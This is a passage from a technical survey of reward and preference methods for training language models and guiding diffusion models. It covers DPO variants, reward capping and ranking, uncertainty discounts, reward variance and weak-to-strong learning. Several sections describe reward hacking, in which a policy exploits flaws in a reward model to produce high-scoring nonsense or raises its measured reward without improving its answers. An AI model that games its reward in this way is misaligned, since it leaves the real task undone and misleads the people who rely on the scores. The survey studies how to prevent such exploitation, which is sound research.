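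It was nevertheless worse at writing plans. The table gives win rates against answers from larger models, including a third method described below.

| Task and opponent | DPO | Conservative DPO | Geometric DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plans, against GPT-4 | 66.2% | 35.7% | 72.4% |
| Plans, against PaLM 2-L | 83.2% | 76.0% | 85.5% |
| Helpful replies, against PaLM 2-L | 86.2% | 83.3% | 88.9% |
| Summaries, against PaLM 2-L | 16.9% | 17.2% | 19.3% |

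The paper attributes this to a mismatch between judging answers and writing them. Judging requires accurate preferences, whereas the models wrote by always choosing the most likely next token. If the reference model strongly favors a mediocre answer, accurate, moderate rewards may be too small to displace it, while DPO's exaggerated rewards are large enough. The formula for the best policy implies that a smaller λ would also give moderate rewards more influence, so the choice of λ may be part of the problem.

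Geometric DPO multiplies the implicit reward gap inside the loss by 2p − 1, where p is the labeled probability that the preferred answer is better. The factor is 0.9 for a clear preference of 0.95 and 0.1 for a near tie of 0.55. Near ties therefore have little influence, and training doesn't force the probabilities of the two answers back into balance. However, the method sets no limit on the gap, since the loss keeps falling as the gap grows for any p above 0.5. The results also depend on a single rater, PaLM 2-L, which both supplied the labels and judged the answers.

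A 2025 method, DPO-PRO, penalizes confidence specifically where preferences are weak. Kim, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization*, start from an estimate q of the share of people who prefer the first answer. An adversary may shift q by up to √(ρq(1 − q)), where ρ sets its strength, and always shifts it against the policy's current preference. The resulting loss is the DPO loss for q plus

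√(ρq(1 − q)) × |g|

except where the shifted probability would leave the range from 0 to 1.

At ρ = 0.1, a preference of 0.9 becomes 0.81 in the worst case, and the best gap falls from 2.2 to 1.4. A preference of 0.6 could become 0.45, which would reverse it, so the best gap is zero. The best gap is also zero for every other preference between 0.35 and 0.65. The penalty disappears when q is 0 or 1, as in ordinary binary comparisons, so the method differs from DPO only when the labels are soft.

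Kim and colleagues fine-tuned Phi-3-mini on comparisons from UltraFeedback, a collection of varied instructions, after flipping some of the preference labels. They compared DPO-PRO with DPO and with DrDPO, which guards against changes in the whole dataset. The table shows how often a reward model scored each policy's answers above the preferred answers in the dataset.

| Method | No flips | 30% flipped | 60% flipped |
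|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 29.8% | 28.2% | 21.8% |
| DrDPO | 29.4% | 29.1% | 21.4% |
| DPO-PRO, ρ = 0.008 | 32.6% | 27.8% | 22.0% |
| DPO-PRO, ρ = 0.1 | 27.2% | 27.0% | 24.1% |

In the paper's figures, DPO-PRO does worse than both competing methods when 30% of labels are flipped, although the text describes it as best at every noise level. Its clearest advantage is at 60%, where most labels are flipped and a true preference of 0.9 becomes 0.42. Any method that learns less from the labels should do better under those conditions. With no flips, a language model acting as judge slightly preferred DPO to all versions of DPO-PRO.

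In a second task, a model wrote rules for deciding which mothers should receive calls from a health program. Without label noise, DPO won 55.0% of comparisons and DPO-PRO only 35.3%. With 30% noise, DPO fell to 45.0%, but DPO-PRO rose to 63.9%. Worse labels shouldn't improve a method by 29 points, so chance probably accounts for much of the difference.

### Matching a reward model's gaps

A trained reward model also provides finite targets, and it can give strong and weak preferences different reward gaps. Fisch and colleagues distill the reward model into the policy by minimizing, for each pair of answers, the squared difference between the reward model's gap and the policy's implicit gap. The pairs don't need labels, and if they are varied enough, this produces the same policy that reinforcement learning on that reward model would ideally produce.

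Because any single reward model may be wrong, they also distilled from a set of five. On each small batch of examples, they trained the policy to match whichever reward model it already fit best, and they added a penalty to keep it from giving the reference model's answers too little probability. They derived this method from a worst-case objective, in which the policy should improve on the reference model according to every reward model in the set.

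Their main experiment used a biased sample of comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts. A separate "oracle" reward model defined which summary in each pair was truly better, and this was the longer one in 61% of pairs. They used its labels to select training sets of 30,000 pairs, in which the share won by the longer summary ranged from 20% to 80%. A policy could therefore learn a rule about length that didn't hold in the test data.

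All the distilled policies beat DPO and IPO when the longer summary won at most half of the training pairs, and distilling the family of reward models usually worked best. When the longer summary won more than 60% of the pairs, distilling a single reward model worked best. The differences were small on Anthropic's helpfulness data, where the researchers introduced no bias. The family policy beat the starting model in 65.8% of comparisons, and DPO did so in 64.2%. In direct comparisons with DPO, the family policy won 49.7% and lost 46.9%, while the single-model policy won and lost equally often.

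Several details suggest that the extra information mattered more than lower confidence. Adding the penalty to plain DPO gave it a finite best gap but didn't bring the benefits of distillation. The five reward models had learned from samples with different length biases, and policies trained on data that favored short summaries often matched a reward model with the opposite bias. A family of reward models taken from different training stages of a single model brought no improvement. The researchers had to know that length was the problem to build a useful family.

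### Capping the reward

Preference As Reward, the method that Fu and colleagues propose, changes the reward during reinforcement learning. It generates an answer from the reference model as well, and uses

σ(r − r_ref)

in place of the policy's score r, where r_ref is the score of the reference answer. This is the Bradley-Terry probability that the policy's answer is better. It starts near 0.5, rises to 0.88 when the score is 2 points higher and to 0.98 at 4 points, and never exceeds 1.

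They trained Gemma 2 2B on UltraFeedback prompts with PPO. The table gives results after one pass through the data. Win rates are measured against the starting model and adjusted for answer length. MT-Bench is a set of two-turn conversations scored out of 10.

| Reward | Win rate | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 50.0% | 4.56 |
| Raw score | 0.1% | 1.93 |
| Score minus mean, divided by standard deviation | 0.0% | 1.51 |
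| Score rescaled to run from 0 to 1 | 67.0% | 4.88 |
| Preference As Reward | 70.8% | 5.06 |

When trained on raw scores, the policy produced text that the reward model scored highly but no reader would like. When asked for slides on chip design in aerospace, it wrote about "celestial gardens" and "holographic compass landmarks".

The raw-score baseline was easy to beat because the KL penalty was only 0.005. In another test, raising the penalty from 0.01 to 0.1 lowered the reward model's score but improved the win rate. Rescaling scores to run from 0 to 1, which essentially divides them by a constant, did nearly as well as the sigmoid, so much of the benefit in the first pass probably came from smaller rewards. In a second pass, the rescaled version declined while Preference As Reward held steady, so the sigmoid's shape seems to matter in longer training.

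There is direct evidence that the highest scores are the least reliable. The reward model's predicted probability that the policy's answers would be preferred followed the measured win rate up to about 0.8 (a reward gap of 1.4), and the relationship weakened above that.

A cap doesn't remove the incentive to exploit the reward model. If a good answer scores 3 points above the reference and a nonsensical one scores 10 points above it, the sigmoid shrinks the difference between them from 7 to 0.047. At λ = 0.005, the ideal policy would still multiply the odds of the nonsensical answer over the good one by about 13,000. In practice, the small difference slows learning in this region, and Fu and colleagues describe the method as delaying reward hacking. The method barely raised the best win rate reached during training, but it made the choice of when to stop less critical.

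The method had less effect with GRPO. Llama 3.1 8B's win rate fell from about 0.68 to 0.52 with raw scores and ended near 0.62 with Preference As Reward, while Qwen3-4B did slightly better with raw scores. Fu and colleagues attribute the weaker effect to GRPO's lack of a critic, a second network that predicts future reward and becomes unstable when rewards are large. GRPO's normalization, which undoes part of the shrinking, may also contribute. DPO reached about 0.74 with Llama after a short training run, despite having no cap.

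### Ranks instead of scores

In *InfAlign*, Balashankar, Sun and colleagues (2025) bound the reward by converting it to a rank. They sample 100 answers to a prompt from the reference model and reward a new answer with the share of them that it outscores, counting ties as half. They call this reward "calibrated". A value of 0.9 means that the answer outscored 90% of the reference model's answers to that prompt. The reward model's scores can still be wrong, so "calibrated" here does not mean that confidence matches accuracy.

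Scaling a reward model's scores doesn't change their ranks, so an overconfident reward model and a flattened copy of it give identical rewards. Ranks also limit the reward for extreme scores, because an answer can't do better than beating all 100 samples. However, ranks enlarge small differences. If a prompt has many equally good answers and the reward model separates them by hundredths of a point, their ranks still range from 0 to 1.

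Balashankar and colleagues tested the method under a reversed correlation. In the training data, they added a phrase to the start of the preferred answers, using "Sure" for helpfulness and "Sorry, I can't help you with that" for harmlessness. In the test data, they added the phrases to the worse answers instead. The calibrated reward models picked the better answer more often than the uncalibrated ones, which suggests they relied less on the phrases.

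This result is hard to attribute to the ranks themselves, because converting scores to ranks never reverses the order of two answers to the same prompt. It can turn a wrong order into a tie but can't make it right. Ties or some other difference between the models must have produced the improvement, so the experiment is weak evidence that bounded rewards protect against misleading cues.

### Discounting uncertain rewards

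Scaling, capping and ranking treat a reward the same way whether or not there is reason to doubt it. An alternative is to lower a reward according to how uncertain it is. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, start from a probability distribution over the reward of each answer, for example from several reward models. An adversary may replace this distribution with a worse one, but pays λ times the KL divergence between the two. The adversary's best move leaves an effective reward of

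−λ log E[exp(−r/λ)]

where E is the average over the original distribution. If that distribution is Gaussian with mean μ and variance s², the expression simplifies to

μ − s²/(2λ)

At λ = 1, an answer with a mean reward of 2.0 and a standard deviation of 1.0 drops to 1.5. An answer with a mean of 1.8 and a standard deviation of 0.2 drops only to 1.78, so it now ranks first. Dividing all rewards by a positive constant would not change their order.

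The formula connects several older rules for combining reward models. The effective reward is the average of their scores when λ is very large and the lowest score when λ is very small. For values in between, the Gaussian version resembles an established rule that subtracts a multiple of the variance, except that λ determines the multiple.

That default lowers rewards a lot at the penalty strengths developers often use. At λ = 0.005, as in the experiments by Fu and colleagues, a standard deviation of 0.2 would lower the reward by 4 points. Hahami and colleagues use the same λ for the adversary and the KL penalty for simplicity, but note that the two can differ.

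The Gaussian version can also lower the reward too much when reward models split into groups with different scores. Suppose eight out of ten models give an answer 3 points and the other two give it 0. At λ = 1, the exact formula gives 1.43 and the Gaussian version gives 1.60. At λ = 0.2, the exact formula gives 0.32, but the Gaussian version gives −1.60, which is lower than any of the ten scores.

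Discounting rewards for uncertainty is a choice about risk and doesn't follow from uncertainty alone. Hahami and colleagues show that a Bayesian derivation without an adversary leads to μ + s²/(2λ), which favors uncertain answers. In the example, this would raise the first answer to 2.5, keeping it ahead of the second, at 1.82. A discount makes sense if training steers the policy towards answers that the reward model overrates.

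The discount also depends on how accurately uncertainty is estimated. With five reward models, the estimated variance typically has an error of about 71%. If the reward models share a mistake, such as overrating long answers, their scores will agree and the reward won't be discounted, just as extra votes don't expose a mistake that all annotators make. Hard labels make the estimates worse, because they record preferences of 51% and 99% identically. The paper derives the formula but doesn't test it on language models. Earlier experiments by other groups did find that pessimistic combinations of reward models reduce reward hacking.

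### What a KL penalty cannot fix

Several of these methods work partly by keeping the policy close to the reference model. This limits how far a faulty reward can move the policy, but it also weakens the effect of correct preferences, as shrinking the rewards does. Correcting a mistake requires new information, such as comparisons of the policy's current answers.

The penalty can fail to limit the damage when reward errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that huge errors are rare but more common than in a normal distribution. Fu and colleagues cite *Catastrophic Goodhart*, a 2024 paper by Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, for this finding.

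Suppose the chance that the reference model produces an answer overrated by at least t points is 1/t². One answer in a million is then overrated by at least 1,000 points. A policy that gives such answers 1% of the time gains at least 10 points on average, with a KL divergence from the reference model of only 0.08. One answer in a trillion is overrated by at least a million points, and giving those answers 0.01% of the time gains at least 100 points with a divergence of 0.002. The policy can thus raise its measured reward without limit while the KL penalty shrinks towards zero, without improving its answers.

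The penalty works when the tails are lighter. If the chance that an answer is overrated by more than t points fell as exp(−t), answers overrated by 1,000 points would be so rare that giving them 1% of the time would produce a divergence of 9.9. At λ = 1, the penalty would then cancel almost all of the 10 points gained.

Dividing the rewards by 100 doesn't solve the heavy-tailed case. The first gain falls to 0.1, close to its penalty at λ = 1, but the second is still 1, far above its penalty of 0.002. Capping rewards between 0 and 1 does solve it, because using an exploit 1% of the time can then gain at most 0.01. An uncertainty discount helps only if the reward models disagree about the overrated answers. Hahami and colleagues also warn that estimates of their formula become unstable when the distribution of possible rewards is heavy-tailed, and suggest using a low quantile of that distribution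 instead.

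## When a reward or a classifier gives too small a gradient

Capping or shrinking rewards can delay reward hacking because the policy learns more slowly from them. When the reward is right, this slower learning is harmful. Training moves a learner along the gradient, which gives the rate at which the objective changes with each of the learner's parameters. A signal with a tiny gradient hardly changes the learner, even if the signal is accurate. Flattening a reward model's scores can cause this problem by making them almost equal. When an overconfident classifier steers an image generator, however, flattening the classifier's predictions can increase the gradient.

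### How reward differences become a gradient

Suppose a policy chooses among a few possible answers to a prompt, with a separate logit for each. If it gives answer k with probability π_k, and its average reward is r̄, then raising the logit of answer k changes the average reward at the rate

π_k (r_k − r̄)

An answer therefore affects training only if the policy sometimes gives it and its reward differs from the average. Reward variance combines the two conditions:

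Var(r) = Σ_k π_k (r_k − r̄)²

The reward variance equals half the average squared gap between the rewards of two answers drawn at random from the policy. The gradient is no longer than the square root of this variance.

Suppose a policy produces three answers with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and a reward model scores them 0, 0.5 and 1. The reward variance is 0.15. Now suppose another reward model scores the same answers 0, 0.01 and 0.02, and gives 1 to an excellent fourth answer that the policy produces once in a million attempts. This model ranks all four answers correctly and uses the same range of scores, but its reward variance is only 0.00006. Accuracy, the usual measure of reward models, doesn't reflect this difference because it measures only how many pairs of answers a model ranks correctly.

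Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*, proved that the gradient for a prompt vanishes along with the reward variance, even if the average reward is far from the best possible. A gradient that starts small could still grow quickly. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, ruled this out by showing that the higher derivatives of the objective vanish too. The training time needed to raise the average reward by a chosen amount is at least

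C / Var(r)^(1/3)

where Var(r) is the average over the training prompts for the starting policy. C depends on the chosen amount, the KL penalty, the length of the answers, and how strongly the model's logits respond to its parameters.

Dividing all rewards by 10 divides their variance by 100, which raises this minimum time by a factor of 4.6. For a policy with a separate logit for each answer, the exponent is 1/2, so the minimum time rises by a factor of 10. The bound is useful only for such comparisons, because real training takes far longer than the minimum when C is very small. For answers of up to L tokens, C contains the factor 1/(8L²), which is about one in two million for 512 tokens.

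The bound holds for any measure of quality, including the true reward and its negative, so low reward variance limits how fast training can improve or worsen the answers. For a basic policy-gradient algorithm, *MMR1* (2025) proves that the expected improvement in the measured reward has a lower bound proportional to the prompt's reward variance.

### Separating answers or stretching scores

Razin and colleagues found in preliminary experiments that multiplying small rewards by a constant didn't change their results. Training estimates the gradient from a few sampled answers. When the true gradient is tiny, most of the estimate can be noise, and the multiplication amplifies that noise too. Razin and colleagues also used the optimizer Adam, which divides each update by the recent size of the gradients. This cancels most of the effect of a constant factor, except that the KL penalty then counts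 for less relative to the reward.

They therefore put all reward models on the same scale before comparing them. They drew ten answers to each of 500 prompts from the starting policy, then subtracted the mean of the 5,000 scores and divided by their standard deviation, which makes the total variance 1. Part of this variance comes from differences between answers to the same prompt, and the rest comes from differences in average score between prompts. Only the first part, called the reward variance, helps the policy choose between answers. A reward variance of 0.63 means that 63% of the total variance comes from differences between answers to the same prompt.

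Dividing every reward by the same number does not change this normalized variance. The experiments below therefore concern how well a reward model separates a policy's answers, not whether its scores are all scaled down by the same factor.

### A perfect ranking with slow results

To test the theory, Razin and colleagues needed a true reward they could compute, so they used the scores of a strong reward model, ArmoRM, in place of human judgments. They trained five weaker reward models on comparisons labeled by ArmoRM. The models differed in how many of their training prompts had answers from the policy itself, Pythia-2.8B, rather than from the UltraFeedback dataset.

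They also built a reward model that ranks every pair correctly but has low variance, by dividing the true reward by 1,000 on half of the prompts.

| Reward | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's answers | Accuracy on UltraFeedback answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy's answers for 100% of prompts | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 75% | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 50% | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 25% | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
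| 0% | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |
| True reward, shrunk on half of the prompts | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |

They then trained the policy on each reward with RLOO, an algorithm that samples two answers to a prompt and learns from the gap between their rewards. The perfectly accurate model with a variance of 0.111 improved the true reward much more slowly than the less accurate models did. Across the six reward models, not counting the true reward, the improvement in true reward after one epoch had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own answers. The average of reward variance and accuracy predicted the improvement best, with a correlation of 0.94.

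The slow training with the shrunken reward is not very surprising, since dividing the rewards by 1,000 on half of the prompts is almost the same as discarding those prompts. The unaltered true reward is a better test. In the first couple of epochs, training on a learned reward model raised the true reward more than training on the true reward itself. About three quarters of the variation in the true reward was between prompts, and that variation can't help the policy choose an answer to a given prompt.

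The correlation of 0.83 is also the highest of several. In three variations with a smaller Pythia policy, it was between 0.26 and 0.41. A fourth variation rescaled each reward model so that all had the same average reward variance at the start of training. The variances from before the rescaling still had a correlation of 0.28 with the true improvement, down from 0.41. The theorem can't explain the remaining correlation, because its bound depends only on the average variance. None of these figures is precise, because each comparison used only six reward models.

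Reward variance correlated much more strongly, at 0.98, with the rise in the reward that the policy was trained on. This is partly because the rise is measured in the reward model's units, so if two policies change their behavior equally, the one whose reward model spreads its scores more widely will show the larger rise.

### What happens in longer training

The advantage of the high-variance models was temporary. With longer training, the true reward stopped rising sooner when the policy was trained on a learned reward model than when it was trained on the true reward itself, and in some cases it fell because of reward hacking. The more accurate rewards also tended to achieve the same true improvement with less KL divergence from the starting policy. A developer might therefore prefer a less accurate reward model with a high variance for a short run, but a more accurate one is better for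 a long run or when the KL divergence must stay small.

Reward variance doesn't matter for best-of-N sampling, which generates N answers and returns the one with the highest score. Only the order of the scores affects the choice, so shrinking the gaps between them wouldn't change which answer is returned. For the same reason, Razin and colleagues proved that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for this method.

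Rewards can also have low variance because the answers are about equally good, and a larger gradient is then harmful. *Power Reinforcement Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models with Super-Linear Advantage Shaping* (2026) describes this problem in image generation. Common reward models give nearly the same score to all images made from one prompt and can't distinguish subtle differences in quality. GRPO's normalization gives these tiny score gaps as much influence as large ones. The generator therefore trains mostly on meaningless differences, and its score keeps rising while the images get worse.

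### The same reward model with another policy

Reward variance depends on the policy as well as the reward model, so a reward model that works well for one policy can be nearly useless for another. For example, if a model solves a mathematics problem with probability p and receives a reward of 1 for a correct solution and 0 otherwise, the reward variance is p(1 − p). This is 0.25 at a success rate of 50% and about 0.01 at 1% or 99%. *VCRL* (2025) uses this variance to select problems that the model sometimes solves and sometimes fails. The model's entropy would be a worse guide, since a model can be very uncertain and still produce only wrong answers.

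Razin and colleagues prove a stronger version with two reward models and two excellent answers, A and B. One reward model gives A a reward of 1 and everything else −1, and the other does the same for B. Suppose the first policy outputs A 30% of the time and B 0.01% of the time, and the second policy has these probabilities reversed. For the first policy, the reward variance is 0.84 under the reward model that favors A and 0.0004 under the other. For the second policy, these variances are swapped. Each reward model can therefore train one policy quickly and the other only very slowly, even if both policies start with the same true average reward.

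Both reward models in this example use the whole allowed range from −1 to 1, so they cannot be made sharper. The gradient is small only because the policy almost never produces the answer that would earn the high reward.

To see how much this matters in practice, the researchers trained six policies with four public reward models. The table gives the gain in true reward, with the reward variance in brackets. The policies marked "Instruct" came with their developer's instruction tuning, and the researchers tuned the others on UltraFeedback.

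| Starting policy | GRM-Llama-3.2-3B | RM-Tulu-V2-8B | GRM-Gemma-2-2B | RM-Gemma-2B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B | 0.148 (0.53) | 0.173 (0.54) | 0.176 (0.41) | 0.108 (0.55) |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.167 (0.52) | 0.131 (0.53) | 0.140 (0.42) | 0.094 (0.54) |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.278 (0.56) | 0.320 (0.60) | 0.280 (0.50) | 0.274 (0.64) |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.272 (0.45) | 0.248 (0.47) | 0.248 (0.40) | 0.243 (0.55) |
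| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.124 (0.32) | 0.097 (0.30) | 0.105 (0.26) | 0.101 (0.34) |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 0.099 (0.30) | 0.091 (0.28) | 0.096 (0.25) | 0.094 (0.32) |

The best reward model varies with the policy. GRM-Llama-3.2-3B gave the largest gain for four of the six policies, but RM-Tulu-V2-8B was clearly better for Llama-3.2-1B, despite its lower score on RewardBench (74.5, against 90.9 for GRM-Llama-3.2-3B). For Pythia-1B, the two best reward models were too close to separate, and for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, all four reward models were too close to separate.

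Reward variance accounts for some of this. On answers from Llama-3.2-1B, RM-Tulu-V2-8B had higher variance than GRM-Llama-3.2-3B and produced a larger gain. For the Instruct version, GRM-Llama-3.2-3B had the higher variance and produced the larger gain. But GRM-Gemma-2-2B had the lowest variance for Pythia-1B and did at least as well as any other reward model. RM-Gemma-2B had the highest variance for every policy and the largest rise in its own score, but it gave the smallest true gain for all four policies without the "Instruct" label. It ranked only 64% to 68% of the policies' answer pairs correctly, compared with 70% to 76% for the other reward models.

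No policy came close to the near-zero variance of the theoretical example, so these tests support the theorem only in a mild form. The biggest change was between the two versions of Llama-3.2-1B. All four reward models separated the Instruct version's answers only about half as well as the other version's. The Instruct version also gained less than half as much, though that may be because it had less room to improve. The training algorithm matters too. Pythia-1B's gain from GRM-Llama-3.2-3B fell from 0.148 with RLOO to 0.067 with GRPO.

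The five reward models in the Pythia-2.8B experiment show where the mismatch can come from. The one trained only on UltraFeedback answers was the most accurate on those answers, but it had the lowest accuracy and the lowest variance on the policy's answers. Training on the policy's answers raised the variance from 0.314 to 0.630 but lowered accuracy on the UltraFeedback answers by 13 percentage points. Malik and colleagues found that results can drop when a reward model and a policy come from different lineages, which may have a similar cause.

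A policy also changes during training, so a reward that separates its answers at first may stop doing so. *LLM-as-a-Tutor* (2026) describes a system called DR Tulu that addresses this by grading answers against a list of criteria, which it keeps revising to fit the policy's current behavior.

### Classifiers that steer image generators

A diffusion model makes an image by starting from random noise and removing a little of it at a time, often over 250 steps. In 2021, Dhariwal and Nichol introduced classifier guidance to make the model produce images of a chosen class, such as dogs. At each step, a classifier estimates the probability that the unfinished image shows a dog, and the sampler changes the pixels slightly in the direction that raises the logarithm of this probability.

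The method follows from Bayes' rule, which Sahu, Banerjee and Wu (2026), in *Provably Reliable Classifier Guidance via Cross-Entropy Control*, write as

∇ log p(x | y) = ∇ log p(x) + ∇ log p(y | x)

where x is the noisy image, y is the class, and ∇ is the gradient with respect to the pixels. The diffusion model provides the first term on the right and the classifier provides the second. No network learns anything during this process, but the classifier's gradient steers the generator much as a reward's gradient steers a policy.

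With two classes, let g be the gap between the logit of the chosen class and that of the other. At temperature T, the chosen class has probability p = σ(g/T), and the gradient of log p with respect to g is

(1 − p)/T

A confident classifier gives almost no gradient, which is known as saturation. At a temperature of 1 and a probability of 0.99, the gradient is 0.01. Raising the temperature to 5 lowers the probability to 0.715 and increases the gradient to 0.285/5, or 0.057.

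| Probability at T = 1 | Gradient at T = 1 | Gradient at T = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| 0.92 | 0.080 | 0.076 |
| 0.99 | 0.010 | 0.057 |
| 0.9999 | 0.0001 | 0.027 |

Flattening increases the gradient when the classifier is confident but reduces it when the classifier is unsure. Too much flattening shrinks the gradient again even for a confident classifier. At a probability of 0.99, the gradient peaks at 0.061 when T is about 3.6 and falls to 0.022 at T = 20.

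### Guidance that vanishes too early

*Entropy-driven Sampling and Training Scheme for Conditional Diffusion Generation* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2022) was the first paper to report that this happens in diffusion models. A classifier can recognize a dog from its outline and colors long before the image has any fur. Its prediction is then nearly a hard label, so the gradient vanishes and the diffusion model fills in the details without guidance. The researchers generated 5,000 images and found that the gradient vanished prematurely in almost all of them, at a step that varied from image to image.

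The first remedy multiplies the gradient by the maximum possible entropy divided by the entropy of the classifier's prediction. If the classifier assigns a probability of 0.99 to one of two classes, the entropy is 0.056 and the maximum is 0.693, so the gradient grows about twelvefold. The second remedy trains the classifier with a bonus for entropy in its predictions on noisy images, to make it less likely to become certain.

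They measured image quality by the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the statistics of a neural network's internal representations of generated and real images; a lower FID is better. On ImageNet at 256 by 256 pixels, the two remedies together lowered the FID from 4.59 to 4.09 for a diffusion model that took the class as input and from 12 to 6.78 for one that didn't.

A vanishing gradient can be correct. If an unfinished image can only become a dog, the true value of ∇ log p(y | x) is close to zero, and a perfect diffusion model would add the fur without guidance. Amplifying the gradient at that point departs from Bayes' rule. The improvement in FID suggests that real diffusion models still benefit from the extra guidance, or that the classifiers were overconfident.

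### Calibrated and smoothed guidance

In *Elucidating the Design Space of Classifier-Guided Diffusion Generation*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2023) looked for ways to guide diffusion models with ordinary image classifiers, which are not trained on noisy images. They gave the classifier a prediction of the finished image instead of the noisy one. On ImageNet at 128 by 128 pixels, this lowered the expected calibration error (ECE), averaged over the sampling steps, from 0.36 to 0.28, and the FID from 8.61 to 7.17.

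In the comparisons, lower expected calibration error (ECE) was associated with better images, as measured by FID, where lower is better. A classifier trained on noisy images had an ECE of 0.51 and an FID of 8.27, while an ordinary ResNet had 0.35 and 7.17. Using the ResNet for the noisy early steps and the noise-trained classifier for the last 50 steps gave 0.28 and 6.94.

They also replaced the ResNet's activation function, which has a sharp corner at zero, with a rounded version. Both measures improved as they rounded it more, with ECE falling from 0.34 to 0.07 and FID from 7.17 to 6.61. We can't attribute the lower FID to better calibration alone, because rounding also makes the gradient change more smoothly from one image to the next.

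Another of their changes acts directly on saturation. The logarithm of the softmax probability is the chosen class's logit minus a term that combines all the logits:

log p = z_y − log Σ_k exp(z_k)

They multiply the logits in the second term by 0.5 and leave the first term unchanged. In the two-class example with a probability of 0.99, this raises the gradient with respect to the chosen class's logit from 0.01 to 0.55. The gradient can't fall below 0.5, however certain the classifier becomes, so this change removes saturation, whereas raising the temperature in both terms would only delay it. The formula no longer describes a probability, so better calibration doesn't explain the gain.

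This lowered the FID from 6.20 to 5.27, a larger improvement than the rounded activation function gave. In one example, the classifier's gradient for a picture of a dog faded over the last 50 steps under ordinary guidance. After the change, the gradient followed the dog's outline to the end. Reducing the multiplier further to 0.3 gave a slightly worse FID of 5.30.

Javid, Bagheri and González-Prelcic (2025), in *Enhancing Diffusion Model Guidance through Calibration and Regularization*, built on this method. They confirmed that, for the quarter of images with the highest confidence, the classifier's confidence was near-perfect throughout most of sampling. To counter this, they added a penalty for the distance between the classifier's prediction and a very flat target, which splits 0.9 of the probability equally among all classes and adds the remaining 0.1 to the chosen class.

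The table compares the methods on 50,000 generated images at 128 by 128 pixels. Precision is roughly the share of generated images that look realistic, and recall is the share of the variety in real images that the generator covers.

| Guidance | FID | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier trained on noisy images | 2.97 | 0.78 | 0.59 |
| Entropy-aware classifier (2022) | 2.68 | 0.80 | 0.56 |
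| Adjusted ResNet-101 (2023) | 2.19 | 0.79 | 0.58 |
| Adjusted ResNet-101 with flat target (2025) | 2.13 | 0.79 | 0.60 |

Without guidance, the FID was 5.91. Most of the improvement therefore came from using a classifier. The 2023 changes, which also included a new schedule for guidance strength, contributed the next largest part, and the flat target added little.

Javid and colleagues also tried a plain entropy bonus for the classifier's prediction. On 10,000 images, it lowered the FID from 5.34 to 5.30, while a flat target lowered it to 5.12. They attribute the smaller improvement to the bonus ignoring which class the image should show, so it can pull the image away from that class. The bonus may also do less because its gradient is too small. In the two-class case, the gradient of the entropy is −g p(1 − p), which vanishes as the classifier becomes certain, whereas the pull towards a flat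 target stays strong.

Their attempt to fix the classifier is harder to interpret. Fine-tuning with an extra calibration loss lowered the FID from 6.15 to 5.94 and raised precision from 0.77 to 0.79, but recall fell from 0.68 to 0.66. The loss is a slightly smoothed absolute difference between the confidence of each prediction and its correctness, which is 1 if the prediction was right and 0 if it was wrong. If 80% of predictions are right, a confidence of 0.8 gives an average difference of 0.32, while full confidence gives only 0.20. Unless the smoothing is strong, the loss is lower for overconfident predictions, so better calibration may not explain the gains in FID and precision.

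### When flattening makes the gradient larger

Flattening has opposite effects in the two cases because the signals reach the learner through different formulas. For a policy that chooses between two answers, gives the better one with probability π, and sees a reward gap of Δr, the gradient of the average reward with respect to the logit gap is

π(1 − π) Δr

The gradient from a reward is proportional to the reward gap, so dividing the rewards by 5 always divides the gradient by 5. In classifier guidance, however, the gradient passes through a softmax before it reaches the image. Dividing the logits by a temperature T also scales the gradient by 1/T, but a higher T brings a saturated softmax back into the range where it responds to changes, so the gradient can still grow overall.

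The policy's own softmax can also saturate. With a reward gap of 2, the gradient is 0.5 at π = 0.5 but only 0.02 at π = 0.99. If the policy puts nearly all its probability on a wrong answer, flattening the reward makes the gradient even smaller, so the remedy is to increase the policy's entropy instead.

A larger gradient helps only if it points in the right direction, and neither accuracy nor calibration guarantees that it does. Sahu and colleagues prove this for classifier guidance by adding small, rapid oscillations to a classifier's correct probabilities. For example, adding 0.01 × sin(1000x) to a logit gap changes the probability by at most 0.0025, which tests of accuracy or calibration are unlikely to detect. But it changes the slope of the gap by up to 10, enough to send the image in an arbitrary direction. Raising the temperature doesn't help, because it shrinks the oscillations and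 the useful slope by the same factor.

Sahu and colleagues also prove that a low cross-entropy does ensure good guidance if the classifier is as smooth as the true probabilities. The guarantee is fairly weak because the squared error of the gradient shrinks only with the square root of the classifier's KL divergence from the truth, so halving the squared error can require a KL divergence four times smaller. They therefore recommend choosing guidance classifiers for smoothness as well as accuracy, which fits Ma and colleagues' finding that smoothing the activation function helps.

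## Weak supervisors and strong students: when more confidence helps

In distillation, the teacher usually knows more than the student. The reverse is true when people supervise a model that understands a task better than they do. The student can then do better than its labels, but only if it sometimes disagrees with them. Several methods encourage this disagreement by making the student more confident, and they provide the strongest evidence for sharpening.

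### Learning from a weaker teacher

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, studied the problem with small models in place of people. They trained a small language model on half of a labelled dataset, had it label the other half, and trained a much larger model on those labels. They also trained the large model on the correct labels, which gives a ceiling. Their measure is the performance gap recovered (PGR):

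PGR = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)

where each term is an accuracy. In a side experiment with images, the teacher was AlexNet, with an accuracy of 56.6%. A stronger network reached 64.2% with AlexNet's labels and 74.9% with correct ones, so the PGR was 7.6/18.3, or 42%.

The main experiments used models from the GPT-4 family, and the results varied by task:

- On 22 language tasks, such as judging whether an answer to a science question is correct, students recovered more than 20% of the gap even with very weak teachers. The largest students often recovered more than half.
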